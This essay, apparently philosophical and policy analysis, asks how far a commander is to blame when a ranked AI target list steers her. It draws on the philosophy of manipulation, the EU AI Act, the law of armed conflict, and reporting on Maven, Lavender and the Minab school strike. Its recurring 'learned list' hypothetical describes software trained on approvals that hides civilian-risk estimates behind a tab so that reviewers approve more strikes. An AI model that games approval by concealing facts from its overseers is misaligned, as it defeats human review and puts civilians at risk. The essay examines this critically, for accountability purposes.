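Ernie is the opposite case. He lives in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. A goddess called Diana creates the zygote he grows from, knowing that he will perform a certain action thirty years later. He grows up like anyone else, and nothing bypasses his reasoning. Yet many people think he is less responsible than Bernie, an otherwise identical person whose zygote came about in the ordinary way. Diana's plan can explain that difference in a way that bypassing views can't.

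Most of the manipulator-focused views in De Marco and Cyr's survey are attempts to explain what is special about a manipulator like Diana. Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame if someone else effectively intended her action and intervened to bring it about. Marcela Herdova holds that Ernie is Diana's tool. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the "causal source" of an action, roughly the factor that best predicts it as circumstances change. Ernie's own decision predicts his action fairly well, but a text message from his sister could distract him and make him forget what he was about to do. Diana would have foreseen the message and designed him differently, so her decision is the better predictor.

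De Marco and Cyr test these views with cases in which manipulation has unintended results. In one, the psychologists intend Sally to kill George, but she kills her neighbour Henry instead. In another, she kills George as planned and then kills Henry because he saw her. She seems no more responsible for killing Henry than for killing George, though the psychologists didn't intend Henry's death. Waller's view can't explain this, because it excuses her only for what the manipulators intended.

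The case closest to the learned list involves a machine that changes people's values by radio. Mac is driving it to his next victim when his truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal hits Claudia, a kind woman on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. De Marco and Cyr suspect that anyone who excuses Sally will also excuse Claudia. As with the learned list, people built the means of influence on purpose, but nobody planned its effect on the person it influenced.

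De Marco and Cyr conclude that the cases favouring bypassing views go well beyond natural forces like Natalie's storm. They add that this doesn't mean manipulator-focused views face more problems overall, and that every existing view has to accept some counterintuitive results. The accidents are still some evidence against the view that a person's responsibility depends mainly on whether someone planned her action.

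### A manipulator who keeps her on course

Gideon Yaffe's view is more closely connected to machine training. He compares a person conditioned by a manipulator with one conditioned in the same way by bad luck. If the unlucky person begins to respond to reasons differently, nothing stops her. But a manipulator watches for such changes and reverses them, so fewer lives are open to his victim.

Yaffe suggests that this "tracking" doesn't require an intention. If so, a list that is still in training can resemble a manipulator in a way that an old template can't. If commanders started opening their tabs, training might replace the display with one that got more approvals. The template wouldn't change, so commanders could escape its influence just by changing their habits. Once training stops, the learned list would be no harder to escape than the template.

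De Marco and Cyr have two objections to making tracking the whole explanation. First, if Sally's psychologists died immediately after the operation, she would be no more responsible for the killing. Second, in an example of Harry Frankfurt's, a neuroscientist monitors Frank's brain, ready to intervene if he is about to make the wrong choice. Frank makes the right one unaided, and many philosophers think he is responsible for it, although the neuroscientist would have blocked any alternative.

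So tracking doesn't seem enough to excuse the commander. But tracking does matter to anyone trying to protect her, because continued training can undo the benefit of teaching her to open tabs.

### The businessman and the coffee

Deery and Nahmias also appeal to experiments on what ordinary people think, which De Marco and Cyr describe briefly. Phillips and Shaw (2015) compared how people judge someone who does what a manipulator intended with how they judge someone whose action is an accidental result of the manipulation. The difference in blame was small, and no one in the stories changed as drastically as Sally.

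Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran a more elaborate series of studies. In one story, someone drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill, and he does. In another, the cause is natural. A nut falls into a businessman's coffee, and because he is the sort of person who would rather kill someone than be scalded, he flips the table and kills the person in front of him.

Deery and Nahmias take the studies to show that people are much less inclined to excuse someone when the cause resembles a physical event. De Marco and Cyr point out another difference between the two stories. The drug gives the businessman a new desire, while the nut only puts him in a situation where he acts on his existing character. People might judge the two men differently for that reason, whatever they think about manipulators.

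The target list would make a cleaner comparison. Researchers could give each participant one of its three histories, keep the commander's hour and decision the same, and ask how much she is to blame. They should ask separately about the engineer, the developers or whoever kept the template, since participants might otherwise blame the commander less to show they blame someone else more. If participants excused her more for the tuned list than for the other two, a manipulator's intention would seem to matter to them. If they treated the tuned and learned lists alike but blamed her more in the leftover case, the display's history of selection would be the likelier explanation.

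### Snacks instead of new values

Even a clear result about Sally would apply only partly to the commander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases like Sally's, which it calls "global manipulation", from ordinary guilt trips and flattery, and says that few philosophers have explored how the two are related.

The psychologists replaced the standards by which Sally would have judged the killing, whereas the commander keeps hers, and by those standards the second strike is a mistake. Sally would still want to kill her neighbour even if she knew everything about him, but the commander would change her mind as soon as she saw the estimate, which she could do with one click.

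She is more like Carl, another of Mele's characters, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and Carl gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether these urges come from the manipulator or arise normally. If he is right, the source of an influence may matter much less when the influence is mild.

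But Carl knows what he is eating, while the commander doesn't know how many people she is putting at risk. If anything excuses her, it is probably her ignorance. How good an excuse that is depends largely on whether she should have looked behind the tab for the estimate, and that may not depend on who put it there.

### A legal test that mentions effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sunstein's 2025 proposal for a legal right against manipulation. Legislators can't wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of manipulation, and Sunstein thinks an approximate one is good enough for making law.

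The European Union's AI Act contains a prohibition that doesn't always depend on anyone's intentions. Article 5 bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be to someone else, so the Act avoids the difficulty Barnhill's definition has with a victim whose mistake hurts other people.

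A civilian version of the learned list might be hospital software that ranks twelve patients for four places in an operating theatre. Because its training rewarded approvals, the software puts the estimated risk of each operation behind a tab. A surgeon approves an operation she would have refused if she had seen the estimate, and the patient dies. The display distorted her decision and contributed to the death, although nobody aimed at either.

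The difficulty is the word "purposefully". The surgeon can see the tab, so it isn't subliminal, and the hospital's lawyers would probably argue that a technique nobody chose can't be purposefully manipulative. But according to a recital to the Act, the provider need not have intended the harm, and according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. This favours including the learned list, but the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could read "purposefully" more strictly.

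Article 5 has a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which also covers either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour and doesn't contain the word "purposefully". But it applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it doesn't cover a surgeon's habit of leaving tabs closed.

The leftover version would be even harder to bring under Article 5. It has the same effect on the surgeon, but calling an old template a manipulative technique would stretch the phrase a long way. The effect alone is therefore not enough to breach Article 5, even though a breach doesn't require an intention to distort.

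None of this protects the commander or the people near her targets, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sold the same ranking software to a hospital and an army could face the prohibition only for the sale to the hospital. An army that wanted a similar test would have to write it into its own contracts and rules for approving software.

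## What follows for the commander

Because the EU's AI Act excludes military software, the people near the commander's targets have to rely on the law of armed conflict and on whatever checks her own force adopts. Neither will help them much if reviewers can't see the relevant facts or have no time to read them. Armed forces publish little about this, but journalists and researchers have pieced together parts of two real systems.

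### Clicking "accept"

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on a single map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, compares it to Google Earth, with white dots that carry details such as coordinates and whether something is friend or foe. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each one. The user picks a target, compares the weapons that could reach it by distance, fuel and time, and orders the strike from the same screen. CSIS says the system also holds information about civilians in the area but doesn't describe how prominently it appears.

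Accounts differ on whether people or software nominate the targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as bases come from a list the US has compiled over decades. Both could be true, since analysts might put a base on the list and software might move it to the top for a particular day years later.

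Human review can be very quick. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program suggested a disused tank as a target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. She reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

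The targeter is one man, and he was accepting potential targets, not authorising strikes, so his story doesn't show that commanders behave the same way. But a commander who receives a list of nominations may assume that somebody examined each one carefully before it reached her. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said in praise of the software that one person did the planning work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. If that person worked twelve hours every day, each target got about five minutes on average.

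In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on the risks of military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

CSIS explains that people check the labels Maven's models attach to objects, but it doesn't mention whether their decisions feed back into training. This matters because an approval can enter training as if it were a fact. Suppose the software flags 100 objects as missile launchers and 70 of them are. A careful reviewer accepts those 70 and rejects the other 30, which gives developers good data for improving the software. If a reviewer accepts all 100, the record shows no mistakes, and training on it would reinforce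 the software's errors. If Maven's developers use approvals this way, the system has something in common with the learned list. If they don't, the targeter's haste is still dangerous, but it doesn't reinforce the software's errors.

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) describes a more direct kind of machine nomination, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender, an Israeli system, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. By their account, the army checked a sample, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then let officers act on its output with little further review. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

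A check like that would catch the error if the software had wrongly marked a woman, but not if it had wrongly marked a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake.

The officers are anonymous, and the Israeli military disputes their account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham reports that the system learned from data about people the army already believed were militants. Even if everything the officers said is true, Lavender therefore differs in an important way from the learned list, which learns from officers' approvals.

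### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. News organisations largely agree that the American target database was out of date and still listed the site as military. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the database. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack. The US government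 has not publicly accepted responsibility.

AI's contribution is less certain. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a Bloomberg investigation that relied on more than two dozen anonymous current and former officials. They said the school went into Maven under its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day, and that some staff had expected the software to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

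Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintained the target list and thought software would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Nothing reported so far shows that software chose to attack the school on its own (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026).

Officials often answer questions about AI by saying that people make the final decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final call on the Minab strike (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). They may both be right, but the commander also makes the final decision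 about the tuned, learned and leftover lists, and a display can still steer her.

On the evidence so far, Minab most resembles the leftover list. An old record survived because nobody updated it, and none of these accounts suggests that anyone kept it because it won approvals. But the failure went beyond framing. Everything on the commander's display is accurate, but the database contained a false classification that careful reading would not have revealed. A date beside the entry might have helped, since targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old images.

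### What she has to check

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. Even so, Lyngaas explains, the law makes American commanders responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use.

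"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances. A commander under rocket fire may have only seconds, while one who reviews a list before an operation can often take longer. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, drew this distinction when she told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as acting without time to plan. The commander in this case has an hour and twelve tabs, so opening them is plainly feasible.

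She might reply that the law should judge her by what she knew. The usual authority for this is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of homes and other property in northern Norway as his troops retreated in 1944. He believed that Soviet forces were close behind and would use whatever he left. They weren't pursuing him in the way he feared, so the destruction turned out to be unnecessary. An American tribunal at Nuremberg nevertheless acquitted him on that charge in 1948, because the situation as it appeared to him at the time was enough for him to conclude honestly that he had to do it. (The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.)

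The Rendulic case protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. If the civilian estimate showed nobody near the second target, and a family moved in unnoticed an hour before the strike, the commander could rely on the case. But Rendulic couldn't easily have found out where the Soviet army was, and the commander can't use his case to excuse ignorance that she could easily have cured. Several states declared when they ratified the Protocol that commanders must decide on the basis of information from all sources "reasonably available" to them. An estimate behind a tab on her own screen is reasonably available, even if she never opens it.

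It is harder to say how far the commander can rely on the ranking itself. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. By that standard, the commander could reasonably rely on the software to identify a building as a weapons store if it has a good record of identifying them, but she could not reasonably treat that record as evidence about civilians.

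### Dividing the blame

Suppose investigators find that the commander's strike on the second nomination was unlawful, or at least badly wrong. Being manipulated usually lessens a person's blame and shifts some of it to the manipulator. If a swindler uses forged papers to get a bank clerk to empty a customer's account, we mostly blame the swindler.

With the tuned list, the engineer is in the swindler's position and deserves a great deal of blame. But his blame doesn't necessarily reduce the commander's. When two guards each skip the same check and a prisoner escapes, neither is less negligent because the other was negligent too. The clerk gets little blame because the forgery was good, not just because there was a forger. If the forgery had been obvious, we would blame the clerk as well.

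The learned and leftover lists have no manipulator behind them, so any blame the commander sheds must fall elsewhere or disappear. One answer is that she keeps all of it, which is close to the Pentagon's official position. An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The advantage of this rule is that somebody always has to answer for a strike and no commander can blame a computer.

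But having to answer for something is not the same as being to blame for it. A minister may have to resign over a clerk's mistake that she couldn't have prevented. The commander had an hour, so it is fair to blame her for not opening the tab. It would be much less fair if her superiors had given her 400 nominations and the same hour, which is nine seconds for each. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed for the failure of a complex system despite having had little control over it. A force that produces its lists faster but still requires a commander to sign them risks using its commanders to absorb blame in this way.

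Perhaps the blame passes to the people who designed or bought the software. The developers of the learned list could have found the problem by watching a few commanders use the screen. Failing to do so was careless, and they are at fault for that whether or not it makes them manipulators. Whoever reused the old template for the leftover list might be just as careless, especially if the template's designers had made it for something harmless, such as lists of spare parts.

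Designers and purchasers can each hold the other responsible, however, as the reporting on Minab shows. Palantir said that finding deficiencies in the intelligence wasn't its job. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. If staff believed that the software would flag old intelligence, and neither the supplier nor the purchaser had agreed that it would, then staff were relying on a check that didn't exist. Palantir has reportedly since changed the software to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The change suggests that the purchaser could have asked for this check before the strike, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was obliged to provide it.

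The purchaser is part of a larger institution, and Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but needs an institutional commitment to doing so. In support of this, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had cut its staff for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, that the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. The review wasn't mandatory. If the Central Command team had to review 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour day, the cut would reduce the staff time available for each target from about seven minutes to 43 seconds.

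The UN mission also directed its criticism at the state. It found that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because the United States attacked while aware of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian object. The mission made this finding on reasonable grounds. It is not a conviction, and it doesn't establish the state of mind of any named commander.

Blaming the institution makes sense when many small failures add up to a large one. The analyst who used the wrong tool in 2019, the officials who left two databases unconnected and the reviewers who trusted old images may each have made a fairly ordinary mistake. Only the institution could have fixed all of them. It can also do things no individual can, such as publishing the inquiry, compensating families and changing the procedure. But individual people decide to cut an institution's staff, and an inquiry that blamed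 only "the system" would excuse them.

This leaves the possibility that nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people may not be responsible for what a learning machine does if they could not predict or control it. The developers of the learned list could say they did not know training would produce a closed tab.

They didn't need to predict the tab, however. A sales manager who pays for every sale and never checks how his staff make them can't say which lies they will tell, but he should expect some. Developers who reward approvals and never check what reviewers have read are in much the same position. There would be a real gap only if the commander, the developers and the force all missed an error despite taking reasonable care. That could happen, for example, if the estimates were on the first screen, the tests went well, and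 the display misled only commanders who had been awake for thirty hours, for reasons nobody understood until later. Then it might be right to blame nobody, but the force would still owe the victims compensation and an honest account, much as a driver whose brakes fail without warning owes something to the person he hits.

For the learned and leftover lists as originally described, all the answers except the last are partly right. The commander should have opened the tab, the suppliers should have tested the display, and the force should have required them to.

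### What excuses her

How large the commander's share is depends on what she could have noticed and what she had heard. The table varies both.

| Where the estimate is | Nobody warned her | Someone warned her that reviewers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a labelled tab, one click away | A partial excuse, because she had some reason to trust the first screen | Hardly any excuse |
| On a server that only the supplier can reach, with nothing on her screen to show that it exists | A nearly complete excuse | A partial excuse, if she asked for it and had to decide before it arrived |

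The table applies to all three lists. Suppose a colleague has told a commander using the tuned list that an engineer hid the estimates behind the tabs. If she leaves the tabs closed anyway, she has hardly any excuse, even though the display is manipulative. Another commander uses the leftover list, with the estimate on the supplier's server and no sign of it on her screen. She is nearly blameless, although nobody manipulated her. So whether there is a manipulator doesn't settle how strong a commander's excuse is. Philosophers find something similar when they replace the manipulator with a storm in thought experiments about free will, though the victims in those cases change far more than the commander does.

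Manipulation still matters indirectly. An engineer who wants approvals has a reason to make his trick hard to notice, and training that rewards approvals can make faults hard to notice without anyone intending it. An old template's faults don't become harder to notice over time. Evidence that a list is tuned or learned is therefore some evidence that its faults were hard to detect, and to that extent it helps the commander. It helps her less if the fault turns out to be obvious.

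Some warnings count for little. She learns less from a sentence on page 40 of a manual than from a colleague who says that people often miss the second tab. A general warning gives her a reason to make general checks. After Minab, for example, any commander who uses a target database has reason to ask how old its entries are, even if nobody has warned her about a particular entry.

A force also can't protect itself just by issuing warnings. If it tells commanders to verify everything but allows them nine seconds for each target, it has warned them of a danger they can't do anything about. The warning then strengthens the case against the force, because it shows that someone there knew about the danger.

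### Three checks

During her hour, a commander can test whether the display is steering her, though she can't inspect the engineer's emails or the training records. The test doesn't require her to decide whether the display manipulates her. The times below assume two minutes to read an entry and half a minute to open a tab and read the estimate.

She can have a deputy read the twelve nominations in random order and choose four before hearing her choices. Reading a shuffled version herself would not prove much, because she would remember what she chose earlier. If they agree, the order probably didn't matter much. If she picked the second nomination and the deputy picked the one that was originally seventh, they should compare those two. The difference may come from judgement rather than order, so one disagreement is only a reason to look again. A force that kept the results from hundreds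 of lists could find out more, as in the experiments that separate sensible reliance on a ranking from weakness.

The deputy needs 24 minutes, but he can work while she does her own reading. She needs perhaps five minutes to discuss any differences.

She should also look at the same fields for every target, in the same place. For the original list, this means opening twelve tabs, which takes six minutes. Doing so would have revealed the problem with the second nomination. Reordering the list might not have, because the deputy could also have left the tabs closed. Checking the same fields also guards against an engineer who shows civilian estimates only when they are low. Someone on her staff could put the fields in a single table, with a row for each target and columns for the civilian estimate, the date of the latest image and the last person to verify the site. Empty cells should stay visible,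 because a missing estimate is easy to mistake for an estimate of zero.

This check is feasible even at Maven's pace. At half a minute each, checking 1,000 targets takes eight hours and twenty minutes, less than one person's shift. Checking 5,000 takes about 42 hours, which four people could cover in a day. Half a minute is long enough to notice that an image is seven years old, but not to find a new one.

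Finally, she should ask what signal the ranking was trained on. If it was trained on approvals, a high rank may mean only that reviewers tend to approve targets presented that way, as when putting the estimates behind a tab raised approvals from 60 to 75. If it was trained on verified identity, she can trust the ranking more about what a building is, but not about who is near it. If nobody can tell her, she should treat the order as if it were alphabetical. Now that she has been warned, she would have less excuse for following the ranking blindly.

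It is better for the force to ask this question when it buys the software, and again after every update. An hour's meeting with the supplier could produce one line at the top of the list, which a commander could read in seconds. But the steering can come from sources other than the trained ranking. The leftover list would pass this check because its tabs came from a template.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | The commander's time |
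|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the list | A choice that depended on rank | A fact that neither reader sees | 5 minutes, plus 24 for a deputy |
| View the same fields | Missing, uneven or outdated information | A false entry with a recent date | 6 minutes |
| Ask about the training signal | A reason to distrust the order | Faults that didn't come from training | Under a minute, after an hour's work by the force |

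Together they take about twelve minutes of her hour. If she has only five minutes, she should open the tabs for the four targets she means to strike, which takes two.

### Staff officers frame things too

One objection is that this holds software to a standard nobody applies to people. A staff officer who prepares a briefing also decides what goes first and what goes in an annex. He may favour the option he spent all night on, or leave out a figure because he knows the commander dislikes long briefings. If Albergotti's sources are right, people, not software, compiled the list that included the school at Minab.

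This is a good reason to use the checks on human lists as well, and they don't require a computer. But human lists differ from software-generated ones in two ways. The commander can ask a staff officer why he put a target second, and he may tell her or look uncomfortable. Different officers also frame things differently. If twenty headquarters prepare their own briefings and one puts civilian estimates in an annex, an inspector can notice the difference by comparing them. But if all twenty use the same software and it always puts the estimates behind a tab, there is no difference for the inspector to notice.

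A stronger objection is that ranked lists might reduce mistakes overall. Software can read more reports than any staff, and it doesn't get tired. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the attack on the school, and software is good at both. He compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but, he says, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. If that is true of target lists, a commander who distrusts her list could kill more civilians than one who follows it.

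The evidence for this is thin. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. CSIS claims that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. But the most striking evidence in its explainer is that about 20 people in an exercise matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That comparison measures speed and staffing, not how often either group identified its targets correctly. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old for software that changes so quickly, and they cover labelling objects, not choosing strikes.

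*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased in Somalia after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that such systems have already made war safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have raised the toll by itself. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is also secret, so outsiders can't compare them with the rest.

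Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria that shows how an accurate detection can mislead. During the raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who survived, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but flagging it during a raid may have made it look like a threat.

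Suppose, though, that the optimists are right and ranked lists do reduce mistakes. Say 10 of every 100 strikes are wrong when staff prepare the lists, and 6 when software does. A force should then prefer the software, but that wouldn't justify leaving the estimates in a closed tab. If showing them on the first screen would reduce the wrong strikes to 3 in 100, leaving them in the tab would lead to three more, and the staff's worse record would not excuse those.

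A lower error rate can still mean more mistakes in total if the number of strikes rises. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. With 100 strikes a day and an error rate of 10%, a force makes 10 mistakes a day. With 1,000 strikes a day, it would make 60 mistakes at an error rate of 6%, and would have to cut the rate to 1% to stay at 10.

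Hitting more targets sooner may save lives in some wars by shortening them, but the war with Iran was still going on nearly nine months after the first strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.
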